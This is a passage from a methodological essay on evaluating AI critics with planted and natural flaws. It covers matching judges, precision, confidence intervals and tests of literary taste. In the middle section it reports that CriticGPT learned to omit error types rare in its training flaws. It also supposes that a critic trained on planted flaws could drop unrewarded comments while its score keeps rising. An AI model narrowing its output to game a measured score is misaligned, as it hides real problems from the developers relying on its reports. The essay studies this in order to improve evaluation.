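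When the team accepted "a similar problem" instead, its own system's score rose from 16% to 26%. An older system, AgentReview, went from 6% to 18% and moved from third place to second. The retraction comments were often too vague to show which standard was fairer. With planted flaws, the experimenter writes the descriptions and can make them precise enough to use the strict standard.

### Errors by the matching judge

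People could compare 200 short critiques with the reference descriptions in a day or two. Teo and colleagues had far too many reviews to check by hand, so they used OpenAI's o3 as the matching judge. They gave it the original paragraph, the altered one and the review, and asked whether the review had caught the contradiction. They ran it ten times on each review and averaged the answers.

To measure how often o3 gave credit wrongly, the researchers showed it reviews of 26 unaltered papers and asked whether the reviews had caught contradictions that could have been planted in those papers but weren't. The right answer was always no, and o3 gave it 99.9% of the time. On outlines, which mention more of a paper's content and so offer more false matches, o3 was right 97.4% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 72.4% of the time.

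The judge's mistakes came from comments that were on the right topic but didn't identify the flaw. One of the contradictions was the missing formula symbol described earlier. The outline of the unaltered paper included a complaint about a "logical inconsistency" in the paper's reasons for using that symbol. GPT-4.1 counted this as a match in all ten runs, even though the complaint assumes the symbol is present. Averaging repeated runs doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

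In another case, the authors claimed that their improved algorithms were no more complex to compute than the originals, and the planted version claimed that they were more complex. According to the outline, the new algorithms were indeed more complex. This partly matched the planted claim, yet o4-mini gave the outline credit in half of the runs and o3 did so in 30%.

The team also found 50 reviews by hand that had caught the planted contradiction. o3 recognized 86.8% of these, which is the judge's sensitivity, or the share of real matches it accepts. Its specificity, the share of non-matches it rejects, was 99.9%.

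With both figures, an experimenter can correct a detection rate for the judge's errors. If the true rate is *t*, the judge accepts a share of the real matches and a few of the rest:

observed rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose o3 reads 100 of the wordy critic's reviews of the flawed essays and finds a match in 60. With the figures from the Contradiction Benchmark, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.868 + 0.999 − 1), or about 69%.

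This correction assumes that o3 makes errors on the essays as often as it did on the papers. Suppose people then read the same 100 critiques and find that o3 overlooked five real matches and accepted three comments that were about the right sentence but the wrong fault. The true count is then 62. On these essays, o3's sensitivity was 57/62 and its specificity was 35/38, both about 92%, and the formula gives 62% with those figures. Correcting with the figures from the papers gave a less accurate estimate than leaving the score uncorrected.

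I'd doubt the high specificity figure first. Teo and colleagues measured it on reviews of unaltered papers, which had no planted error for a critic to comment on. A critic reading an altered text is more likely to find something odd about the altered sentence and misdescribe it, which makes the judge's decision harder.

The sensitivity is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 reviews. Its 95% interval runs from about 75%, which would give a corrected rate of 80%, to about 94%, which would give 64%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected rates can be unstable when the calibration set (the hand-checked examples used to estimate the judge's errors) is small.

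It also warns against using one calibration for several models if the judge's accuracy differs between them. Applying the same correction to both critics can widen the gap between their scores but never change their order. If the judge misses more matches in long critiques, the wordy critic's score will be too low, and only checking each critic separately will reveal this. In the invented data, human checks confirm o3's count of 48 for the terse critic, because its one false match and one missed match cancel out.

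Testing an automatic judge only on cases where people agree makes it look more accurate than it is. Xi and colleagues had two people decide whether a critic had found the error in 285 cases. The judge accepted 62 of the 63 cases where both people said the critic had found it, and rejected 184 of the 190 where both said it had not. But the researchers left out the 32 cases where the two people disagreed, which were presumably the hardest.

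### Comments that match no planted flaw

The wordy critic made 800 comments, and 62 of them identified planted flaws. Many of the other 738 may also be right. Counting them all as false alarms gives the critic a precision of 8%, which could be too low.

The original essay about the library roof has a flaw that nobody planted. It was supposed to argue that the county should pay for the repair, but it gives several reasons to mend the roof and none why the county should pay instead of the town. A critic that pointed this out would be right, and the point is arguably more important than the one about the bus.

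The experimenter therefore has to sort the comments. The table does this for both critics, with examples based on the library essay:

| Kind of comment | Example | Terse | Wordy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | "The fact sheet has no weekend bus." | 48 | 62 |
| Natural flaw | "Why should the county pay, and not the town?" | 62 | 178 |
| False alarm | "You never answer the point about online borrowing." | 14 | 170 |
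| Nitpick | "You use 'two' twice in one sentence." | 16 | 240 |
| Remark on taste | "The boy at the kitchen table is sentimental." | 20 | 150 |
| Total | | 160 | 800 |

Nine percent of the terse critic's comments are false, but counting every unmatched comment as an error would put the figure at 70%. That method also lowers a critic's apparent precision when it finds more natural flaws. If the terse critic found 30 more and changed nothing else, its apparent precision would fall from 30% (48/160) to 25% (48/190).

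Natural flaws can also lower the detection rate, because a critic limited to a few comments may use them on genuine mistakes and leave out the planted one. Xi and colleagues chose papers that had passed peer review, partly because a critic might otherwise lose points for reporting a genuine error.

Raters need to split any comment that makes several claims before sorting it, or a true claim could mask a false one. For each resulting comment, they can first ask whether it can be checked against the essay, its sources or its instructions. If it can't, it is a remark on taste. If it can and is wrong, it is a false alarm. If it is right, it is either a natural flaw or a nitpick, depending on how an editor would likely react. Two raters should sort the comments separately, without knowing which critic wrote them, and keep a category for comments they can't resolve.

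Sorting a random sample of two comments per essay, instead of all 738 comments, would give the share of false alarms to within about six percentage points. Sampling from every essay is better than taking all the comments on 25 of them, because a critic that misunderstands an essay may make several related mistakes about it.

The rules for sorting need to be ready before the results arrive, as an experiment in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) illustrates. The experiment used models that predict whether stroke patients will die or become dependent on care. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor, and left eight others clean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then looked for problems in each model, using only that model's predictions.

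Astra reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them. Of these, 655 (60%) failed under a rule the researchers had set in advance, though they had expected no more than 10% to fail. On closer inspection, 412 of the failures were real effects that were too small to pass, and another 79 were real for some patients. Only the remaining 164, or 15% of the reports the program could check, described something the researchers could not find in the model.

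The second result is more informative, but Liu and Yang chose its categories after seeing the reports, as they acknowledge. Another team might have drawn the line between a small effect and no effect elsewhere. With a pilot on a few texts, they could have learned that Astra would report many small effects and written a rule for these beforehand.

Astra also listed more problems per run in the clean models (17.3 on average) than in the flawed ones (10.0). Perhaps it reported fewer small irregularities when it had a large one to report. If critics of prose do the same, their comments on clean controls won't be typical of their unmatched comments on flawed texts, and the experimenter should sort samples of both.

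The clean control essays are still the best guide to how a critic treats a good essay. In the invented data, the terse critic raises at least one false alarm on 11 of the 100 clean essays and the wordy critic on 79. Only about one in five of the wordy critic's comments on the flawed essays is false, but most people who gave it a good essay would get at least one false alarm.

### Longer critiques and extra attempts

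The wordy critic found 14 more planted flaws than the terse one, but it made five times as many comments. To compare them fairly, the experimenter can count how many planted flaws each critic finds when both are limited to the same number of comments.

One way to compare the terse critic with the wordy one is to count only the first few comments each makes on an essay. Suppose the terse critic finds 47 of the flaws in its first two comments on each essay, and the wordy one finds 33. Someone with time to read only two comments per essay should then choose the terse critic. This works only if the experimenter asked the critics to put their most serious comments first. Otherwise, a critic that works through the essay from top to bottom will lose credit for flaws near the end.

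Xi and colleagues asked for the most serious errors first, and the ranking of the critics depended on how many passages per paper they counted. With one passage, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 6.6% of the errors and DeepSeek Reasoner found 5.9%. With three, the figures were 15.7% and 16.3%, and with ten they were 19.8% and 35.2%. The researchers also limited the length of each passage so that a critic couldn't return the whole paper.

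In the medical audit, the planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, so a doctor could have read only the first item and rarely missed a planted flaw that Astra had found. The first item was the problem Astra ranked as worst, but it wasn't always serious. In 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, Astra listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those 21 the researchers could not find the first listed problem in the model.

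Extra attempts raise the detection rate too. If a critic has probability *p* of finding each flaw in a single attempt, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts finds the flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A critic that detects 30% of flaws in one attempt would reach 51% with two attempts and 76% with four.

Real attempts are not independent. In the test by Teo and colleagues, a single review by their system caught 28.3% of the contradictions, and four reviews together caught 41.0%. If the reviews had been independent, four would have caught about 74%. Nearly every review catches the easy contradictions, and another review rarely helps with the hardest ones. The formula therefore greatly overestimates how many contradictions four attempts will catch, and measuring the real figure requires running all four.

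The team counted four reviews from its own system because two of the rival systems also combined several reviews. It also published the single-review figure, which was still far above the 6% to 7% that the older systems achieved with their usual models.

False alarms also accumulate over attempts. Suppose the terse critic reviews each flawed essay four times and finds 60 of the flaws at least once, in 640 comments. After the experimenter merges duplicates, 45 different false alarms remain. The wordy critic, which raised 170 false alarms in its single attempt, now leads by only two flaws, so its earlier advantage came mostly from making more comments.

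### How precise the result is

Finding 62 flaws in 100 essays doesn't mean that the critic would find 62% of all such flaws. The experimenter could have picked easier or harder essays by chance. The usual 95% margin for a rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a critic catches the planted flaw in 62 of 100 essays, the 95% margin of error is 9.5 points, so the interval runs from about 52% to 72%. Halving the margin would take 400 essays. The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling essays and flaws of this kind. It doesn't account for biased judging or possible differences between planted and natural flaws.

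The formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%. It would give a margin of zero for a critic that found 24 flaws out of 24. The Wilson interval, which Teo and colleagues used for their smaller groups, avoids this and gives about 86% to 100%.

The separate margins for the two critics are a poor way to compare them, because both critics read the same essays and chance affects their scores in some of the same ways. Suppose both find 40 of the 100 flaws, the wordy critic alone finds 22, the terse critic alone finds 8, and neither finds the remaining 30. The wordy critic leads by 14 points. If the critics had read different sets of essays, the margin on this lead would be 13.7 points, so the true lead could be almost zero. Since they read the same essays, only the 30 flaws that one critic found and the other missed affect the comparison. The margin is then 10.4 points, and the true lead is probably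 between about 4 and 24 points.

Running a critic several times on the same essays produces more critiques but no new essays. In the medical audit, an extreme case, Astra examined each of the 24 flawed models three times and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so all three misses were on one model, which had the smallest of the planted reversals.

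The second and third runs therefore added nothing to what the first had shown about other flaws. Liu and Yang allowed for this by calculating an effective sample size:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per model, and *r* is the correlation between runs on the same model. With 72 runs, three per model, and perfect correlation, the effective sample is 72/3, or 24, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. Treating the 72 runs as independent would have given an interval of about 88% to 99%.

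With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample would have been 36. Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether a critic's success on a particular text was luck. But an experimenter who can run 300 reviews will usually learn more by reviewing 300 essays once than by reviewing 100 essays three times.

The same problem arises when several flaws come from one text. The Contradiction Benchmark has 1,164 contradictions but only 257 papers. If one paper is easy for a critic to follow, the critic may do well on every altered copy of it. Even a correlation of 0.1 between results on the same paper would reduce the effective sample size to about 860.

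The audit also included a comparison that experiments on prose could copy. Liu and Yang wrote a script that used no language model to look for the three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. The script had an advantage, since they knew what they had planted and gave it a list of known risk factors, but its result shows that a simple program could match Astra's 96% on these flaws. If a program that only compares dates and numbers with the source finds most of the flaws in a set of essays, a critic's high score on that set is weak evidence that the critic can follow an argument.

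### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a detection rate:

- The number of separate texts, the kinds of flaw, and how many flaws people checked and rejected.
- What the critic could see, and whether its instructions mentioned errors or named the kinds to look for.
- The matching rule, with examples of borderline comments and the detection rate under a stricter and a looser version.
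- Who or what did the matching. For a model judge, this includes its sensitivity and specificity on hand-checked critiques from each critic, the number of critiques checked, and the rates before and after correction.
- The average number of comments per text, the number of attempts, and the detection rate for one attempt and for the first few comments.
- The unmatched comments, sorted into natural flaws, false alarms, nitpicks, remarks on taste and unresolved cases, with the rate at which the people sorting them agreed.
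- The share of clean controls on which the critic raised at least one false alarm.
- A 95% interval based on the number of separate texts and, for two critics, an interval for the difference between them on the same texts.
- The score of a simple program on the same flaws.
- Any rule that the experimenter changed after seeing the results.
- The critiques themselves, so that others can score them differently.

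## Whether planted flaws predict performance on natural ones

Developers want to know how well a critic finds the flaws that writers and models produce without being asked to, not just planted ones. Two studies have used both kinds, and their results seem to conflict.

McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble with inserted bugs in code than with natural ones. Teo and colleagues found that planted errors in research papers were much easier for their review system. It caught 73% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims, but when it reviewed papers that their authors had withdrawn, it reported the stated reason for withdrawal in only 16% of cases.

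The two teams collected their natural flaws in very different ways, which probably explains much of the conflict.

### Bugs that someone had already caught

The natural bugs in the code study came from ChatGPT answers in which a rater, during ordinary work, had pointed out a clear problem and marked the answer down. Raters judged other contractors' critiques comprehensive more often when the code had these natural bugs than when it had inserted ones. They also rated the inserted bugs as more severe.

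McAleese and colleagues explain that the natural bugs were easier because a person had already caught each of them once. Suppose ChatGPT makes equal numbers of easy bugs, which a rater catches 80% of the time, and hard bugs, which a rater catches 20% of the time. Four in five of the bugs that a first rater catches will then be easy. A second rater would catch 68% of the bugs the first rater caught, but only 50% of all the bugs ChatGPT makes.

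The planted bugs were selected in the opposite direction, because contractors were supposed to discard any that a critic found three times out of three. The study therefore compared fairly easy natural bugs with fairly hard planted ones, so it doesn't show that natural bugs in general are easier to find.

A smaller experiment in the same study used natural bugs that could be included without anyone having noticed them first. The team had ChatGPT attempt hard competition problems many times and used the competition's tests to sort the solutions into right and wrong. Contractors then saw one right and one wrong solution and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques of both solutions didn't help them significantly, and the team reports that the critics couldn't spot the bugs. The experiment used an early critic and problems so hard that ChatGPT rarely solved them.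 Still, it shows that natural bugs can be very hard to find when they haven't been selected for having been caught.

### Papers that their authors withdrew

The withdrawn papers came from a collection that Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, built from a preprint site. They started with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn because of critical errors. They removed those whose withdrawal notes didn't name the error ("withdrawn due to some mistakes") and those whose errors a reader was unlikely to find in the manuscript, such as a bug in the authors' code. Of the remaining 1,225 papers, they used 245 for testing. Teo and colleagues used the 211 test papers that had 30 pages or fewer.

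A rater doing routine work had already caught the natural flaws in the code study. In the withdrawn papers, researchers who presumably knew their subject had missed the errors in their own work before posting it. It is therefore not surprising that the flaws in the code study were easier to find than planted ones, and those in the withdrawn papers harder.

The two tests of papers also seem to differ in the number of reviews per paper. The 73% is for four reviews, but Teo and colleagues describe the judge as reading "the review" of each withdrawn paper, which suggests they used only one there. The table therefore gives their system's results with a single review. The other three systems are older review systems with their usual settings.

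| System | Planted, main claims | Planted, all | Withdrawn, exactly the same problem | Withdrawn, a similar problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 60.8% | 28.3% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| AI Reviewer | 11.2% | 6.5% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| AgentReview | 14.8% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| LLM-Review | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 5.2% |

The number of reviews accounts for only part of the difference, since 60.8% is still far above 16.1%. But main claims may be the wrong comparison, because an error that ruins a mathematics paper is often in one step of a proof, several links away from the main claim in the paper's argument. With one review, the system caught 19.6% of the contradictions planted two links from a main claim and 14.5% of those planted three links away. If the errors in withdrawn papers tend to be at similar distances, this may explain most of the remaining gap. That is only a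 guess, since nobody has measured these distances in the withdrawn papers.

Teo and colleagues suggest that their planted errors were easier partly because a model had written them and partly because of the papers' subjects. The review systems were designed for machine-learning conferences, while half of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and many of the rest were in physics. However, when the judge accepted only exactly the same problem, their system did no better on the withdrawn computer-science papers (16.1%) than on the mathematics papers (17.1%). With only 31 computer-science papers, the 95% interval is about 7% to 33%, but even its upper end is well below 60.8%.

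Paper length also explains little of the gap, since the system scored only 17.8% even on papers of ten pages or fewer. It scored 9.5% on papers of more than 20 pages.

The withdrawal notes were a bigger problem. Even after Zhang and Abernethy's filtering, some were as vague as the one about Lemma 9. The looser standard that raised the score to 26.1% may also have accepted comments that identified the right lemma but the wrong flaw.

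The low score also reflects the system and its instructions. Zhang and Abernethy gave models the papers and asked directly for up to five of the most critical problems. OpenAI's o3 identified the reason for withdrawal in 48% of the 245 papers, with two judges required to agree on each match. Teo and colleagues' system had to write a conference review and was instructed to pick out a few points to focus on in the final draft, so it could have noticed the fatal error and left it out.

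The choice of model may also have mattered. Teo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4. In Zhang and Abernethy's test, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 11%, mainly because it reported no problems in 65% of the papers. However, o3 was one of the two judges of its own answers, and the judges accepted as real only about 30% of the problems it reported.

So the 16% is a poor estimate of how well models in general find natural errors, and the drop from 73% to 16% is a poor estimate of how much planting errors inflates a score. A better test would plant errors in sound mathematics papers of similar length, at the points in the argument where withdrawn papers tend to fail, and use the same instructions and number of reviews for the planted and natural errors.

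### Whether critics keep their places

A developer can use planted flaws to choose the best critic even if critics detect planted and natural flaws at different rates. If every critic found natural flaws half as often as planted ones, for example, the critics would rank in the same order on both.

In the table, Teo and colleagues' system comes first in every column, but its lead shrinks from fourfold on the planted contradictions to less than twofold on the withdrawn papers. The order of the older systems also changes, with AI Reviewer last on main claims but second on exact matches in the withdrawn papers. These differences are based on small numbers, since AI Reviewer matched 19 withdrawal notes, AgentReview 12 and LLM-Review 5. The three older systems were within about half a point of one another on the full set of planted contradictions, so that test could not have ranked them.

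McAleese and colleagues examined the question more directly by plotting how often each of their critics caught inserted bugs and how often raters judged its critiques of code with natural bugs to be comprehensive. The two measures agreed in some ways. Searching for longer, higher-scoring critiques generally improved both, and every other model beat a less-trained version of ChatGPT on both.

The important exception was CriticGPT without the search, which did better relative to ordinary ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. The team found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could even be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The team attributes this to CriticGPT having less training compute than ChatGPT and being more cautious, which made its comments fewer but more precise.

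The plot's scores for planted and natural bugs come from different questions. For planted bugs, raters decided whether a critique contained one particular complaint, and for natural bugs, whether it missed any clear and severe problem. The second question is stricter and more subjective, so some of the disagreement between the scores could come from the questions rather than the type of bug.

Even so, a critic that learns to omit rare errors is a serious problem for anyone who trains on planted flaws. Suppose a developer trains a critic on essays with planted wrong dates and claims that contradict their sources. The critic may stop pointing out that an essay never explains why the county, and not the town, should pay for the library roof, because training never rewarded such comments. Its score on new essays with planted wrong dates would keep rising, and the developer would have no sign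 of the problem.

The mix of planted flaws also matters when no model is trained on them. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the 100 errors planted in psychology papers compare with errors in real papers. Seven of the planted errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, which Litvak made by deleting information from a paper. If omissions are more common among real errors than in this set, every system's score is too high as an estimate of its performance on real papers.

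Zubeldia and colleagues make a similar admission about their own errors, and their results show how the mix can decide which critic wins. They planted nearly equal numbers of four kinds of error. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61.3% and Claude Code, a coding agent with much the same instructions, caught 61.0%. The totals hide large differences:

| Kind of error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code |
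|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| Numbers | 79.5% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 71.4% |
| General consistency | 72.7% | 55.6% |

A developer who knows roughly how common each kind of natural flaw is can weight the planted results to match. For example, if half of the natural errors in such papers were numerical and the other kinds were equally common, Claude Code would be ahead by 71% to 67%. GPT-5.5 would be ahead by 65% to 59% if half were instead problems of general consistency. The weighting doesn't help if the planted flaws of one kind are easier to detect than the natural flaws of that kind.

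Software testers have a related problem with mutation testing, in which they make small artificial changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and count how many their tests detect. They can compare this count with the number of real past bugs that the same tests detect. But a larger set of tests tends to detect more of both, so the two counts can rise together even if the artificial changes are nothing like real bugs. The same can happen with critics, since the models in the code study that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more of both the inserted and the natural bugs. A terse critic and a wordy one may rank in the same order on planted and natural flaws only because the wordy one says more about everything. Limiting all critics to the same number of comments removes this explanation.

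### Answers that a rater had called flawless

The code study's main evidence outside code comes from ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code, although CriticGPT had been trained to critique code. Reviewers lowered the ratings of 24% of the answers CriticGPT flagged, compared with 6% when second raters worked without critiques.

These errors were natural, and the first rater had missed them, so they are closer to what developers want a critic to find than the bugs that raters had already caught. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, and the reviewers of that group had also read its critiques, so the difference between the two groups does not show that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding errors.

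The effect of the selection depends on how often the critic flagged an answer. If it flagged one "flawless" answer in four, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of all the answers. Second raters found the same share unaided, so the critic's advantage would be that people had to read only a quarter as many answers. If it flagged half of the answers, the share would be 12%.

An experimenter could separate the effects by randomly assigning the flagged answers to reviewers who see the critique or reviewers who don't. Suppose the reviewers without critiques mark down 15% of the flagged answers. The critic is then good at choosing which answers to check, and reading the critique adds another nine percentage points. Some of those nine points could still come from false complaints that persuaded the reviewers, so the experimenter would also have to check the disputed answers against evidence.

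Even then, the result wouldn't be a detection rate, because the 24% is the share of the critic's alarms that reviewers upheld and excludes errors in the answers that the critic passed. To find out what the critic missed, an experimenter would also need people to examine a random sample of the answers it hadn't flagged.

### Errors that experts have marked

An alternative is to pay experts to mark the errors in texts before any critic is tested on them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains questions in medicine, law, science, programming and other fields, with long answers in which experts marked the errors.

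The most natural errors in the collection are in GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions. The team chose the questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. Two clinicians, who could look things up, reviewed each answer and reported a median time of 29 minutes per question. If the mean was similar, the reviews took around 300 hours in total.

Even with this much care, the experts often disagreed with the answer key. Neither clinician chose the official answer on 97 questions, which the team left out of its results. On the remaining questions, a single clinician was scored in the same way as the models. The clinician judged correctly whether an answer was flawed 58% of the time, and identified the expected error in only 34% of the flawed answers. A critic with a similar score might be missing real errors or describing different ones that are just as real.

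Another part of the collection has 452 arguments by older OpenAI models about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Two or three experts checked every sentence. The team excluded 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%) from the scoring because only one expert objected to each. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it removes many of the cases where a critic's judgement would be most useful.

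The errors in these arguments are only partly natural, because the team told the models to argue for each of two opposite answers. A model told to defend a wrong answer may make different mistakes from one asked for the correct answer. The other three sets in the collection contain planted errors, which models drafted and, in two of the sets, experts revised. Comparing critics' scores on the planted and natural sets wouldn't show much, because the sets also cover different subjects. Recchia and colleagues also warn that the errors in their data may not resemble those of a model that is trying to deceive.

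Expert marking is therefore too expensive and too uncertain to replace planted flaws. It is more practical as a check on them, which needs a much smaller set.

### Checking the ranking on a small natural set

An experimenter who has a planted-flaw test for essays could check it as follows:

1. Collect about 60 drafts of the kind the critic will review, with their assignments and sources. Drafts that an editor later corrected are especially useful, because the correction shows what was wrong.
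2. Have two people look for objective flaws separately, without help from any of the critics in the test. Keep the flaws that both accept once they have seen each other's lists.
3. Record how each flaw came to light. Flaws that a reader noticed at once and flaws that emerged only after publication may differ greatly in difficulty, so they need separate results.
4. Write reference descriptions as precise as the ones for the planted flaws.
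5. Correct each draft, then plant a flaw of the same kind in the corrected version. The planted and natural flaws now come from the same essays, so differences in subject and length can't explain a difference in scores.
6. Run every critic on both sets with the same instructions, number of attempts and limit on comments, and use the same matching judge. No critic should see both versions of an essay in the same session.
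7. Compare the order of the critics on the two sets, and then compare their results for each kind of flaw.

The natural set must stay out of the critics' training data. Otherwise a critic could learn the particular flaws in that set, and the check would have the same weakness as the planted-flaw test.

With only two critics, the rankings on planted and natural flaws will agree by chance half the time. Four critics can be ranked in 24 ways, so an exact match is better evidence, provided their scores are far enough apart to rank.

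Sixty natural flaws are too few to confirm a small difference between two critics. Suppose the first critic finds 12 flaws that the second misses, the second finds 6 that the first misses, and they agree on the rest. The first leads by 10 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error on that lead is nearly 14 points. A slight lead for the second critic on planted flaws would therefore not clearly conflict with this result.

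A small set of natural flaws can still reveal a large reversal in which critic does better, or a kind of flaw that one critic almost never reports. If a critic catches most of the planted contradictions but none of the missing arguments in real drafts, the experimenter should plant more missing arguments and test again. If one critic still does better on planted flaws and another on natural flaws of the same kind, the developer should choose the second critic and collect more natural flaws of that kind.

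## Measuring judgement of taste by other means

Planted and natural flaws can test a critic only where someone can confirm that the flaw exists. For dullness or a false tone, an experimenter can ask readers the easier question of which of two texts is better. Readers may agree on the answer even if they would describe the weakness differently or couldn't describe it at all. If they agree, the experimenter can check whether a model makes the same choice.

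### Degraded passages

The duller version of the library essay replaces the boy at the kitchen table with "many people who lack space at home". Five readers compare it with the original, separately and without knowing which is which. The pair goes into the test only if at least four of them prefer the original. Models then compare the same versions, and a model's score is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the readers.

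The vote is meant to remove edits that made no difference, but some of these pass by luck. Suppose the experimenter makes 100 edits. Forty make no difference, so the readers are guessing. The other 60 do enough damage that each reader has an 80% chance of preferring the original. As with the planted clichés, guessing readers give the original at least four votes 19% of the time, so seven or eight of the 40 edits that made no difference pass, along with about 44 of the 60 damaging ones. Roughly one pair in seven in the finished test then has no real difference to detect. A model with perfect taste would score about 93%, because it would agree with the readers only half the time on those pairs.

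The number of pairs in which readers preferred the worsened version helps estimate how many pairs passed by luck. Readers who are guessing are as likely to give four votes to the worsened version as to the original, while readers who notice real damage almost never prefer the worsened version that strongly. If the worsened version gets at least four votes in eight pairs, then about eight of the pairs that passed probably did so by luck, or fewer if some of the edits were improvements. If five new readers judged the pairs that passed under the same rule, about 33 good pairs and one or two worthless ones would remain.

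The edit must also preserve the content, or readers may prefer the original because it is more informative. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of how models judge research ideas, had people compare 320 ideas with restyled versions. They found that 93.1% had kept their scientific substance. In the other 22 or so, rewriting meant to change only the presentation had also changed the substance.

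In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took five famous passages, by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, and degraded each in six ways. To simplify the vocabulary in the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, for example, Moëll changed "spiteful" to "mean" and "venom" to "anger". DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored every version out of 10 in five separate runs, and a second model, QwQ, scored each version once.

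| Damage to the passage | Average points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Average points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Imagery removed | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rhythm flattened | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Neutral voice | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| All of these | 5.6 | 3.8 |

These averages depend heavily on individual passages. With DeepSeek R1, a neutral voice lowered the score of Woolf's passage by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4, and Woolf's passage alone accounts for about half of the average loss. Repeating the scoring five times doesn't reduce this dependence, because there are still only five passages. The edits that flatten the rhythm and simplify the structure also overlap, since both turn long sentences into short ones.

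Moëll acknowledges that no people took part, so the results show what lowers these models' scores but not whether it should. The models took off little for "mean" in place of "spiteful", which is right only if readers hardly mind the change.

Famous passages are risky for such a test because a model that has memorized *Beloved* can pick out the original without any taste. In another part of the study, DeepSeek R1 named the author or the book for four out of five of the literary originals it scored. Good prose by little-known or unpublished writers would avoid the problem.

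### Edits by professional writers

Professional writers can produce pairs in the opposite direction by improving weak prose. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The paragraphs averaged 205 words, and about three-quarters of them were fiction.

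In a pilot, eight writers described the faults in such paragraphs in their own words, and the researchers grouped the resulting 50 labels into seven categories. In the main study, the writers marked each faulty stretch of text, rewrote or deleted it, and chose a category. Of their 8,035 edits, 28% were for awkward wording, 20% for poor sentence structure, 18% for unnecessary explanation and 17% for clichés. The writers reported only ten faults that fell outside the seven categories.

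These faults of taste occurred naturally and an expert marked each one, so they are the closest thing this subject has to an answer key. To measure how much experts agree, Chakrabarty and colleagues had three writers edit the same 50 paragraphs. The overlap between the stretches of text they marked averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell to 0.23 when the categories also had to match.

One of these paragraphs describes numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two of the professional writers called this a cliché, and the third called it unnecessary explanation. One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", one replaced it with a new image, and one deleted it. All three objected to the same words, so the phrase would make a reasonable test item. But if the reference description were "this is a cliché", a strict matching judge would count the writer who called it unnecessary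 explanation as having missed the fault.

The researchers then had twelve of the writers judge whether the edits had improved the paragraphs. For each of 200 paragraphs, three writers who hadn't seen it before ranked the model's original, a professional's edit and a model's edit, without knowing where each version came from. They ranked the professional's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. The model's edit usually ranked between the two.

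The writers' agreement on these rankings was 0.505 by Kendall's *W*, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. That is weaker than it sounds, because three people ranking at random would average 0.33. All twelve writers had also spent hours editing with the same seven categories, so they had practised objecting to the same things. Readers without that training might have cared less about the edits.

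Paragraph edits also can't test judgement of a whole story. In *StoryScope* (2026), Gemini removed the seven kinds of fault from 278 stories it had written. A classifier that looked only at narrative choices, such as a strictly linear plot or an openly stated theme, scored 95.5% at telling Gemini's stories from human ones before the editing and 93.9% after it. This doesn't measure quality, because a story can be recognizably a model's work without being bad, but it shows that editing can clean up the sentences and leave the larger choices almost untouched. A critic could do well on edited paragraphs and have nothing useful to say about those choices.

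The edits can train models as well as test them. For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models (models that predict human preferences) on pairs in which the professional's version counted as better. On 4,729 test pairs from five collections, their best reward model matched the recorded preferences 74% of the time, while general models such as GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did little better than chance. The 74% figure needs some care, because about a quarter of the pairs came from the same collection of edits as the training data, and another 41% recorded the preferences of crowd voters instead of experts. In a separate test, nine experienced writers preferred the text that the reward model scored higher 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when its score was clearly higher.

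### Pairs with the objective flaws removed

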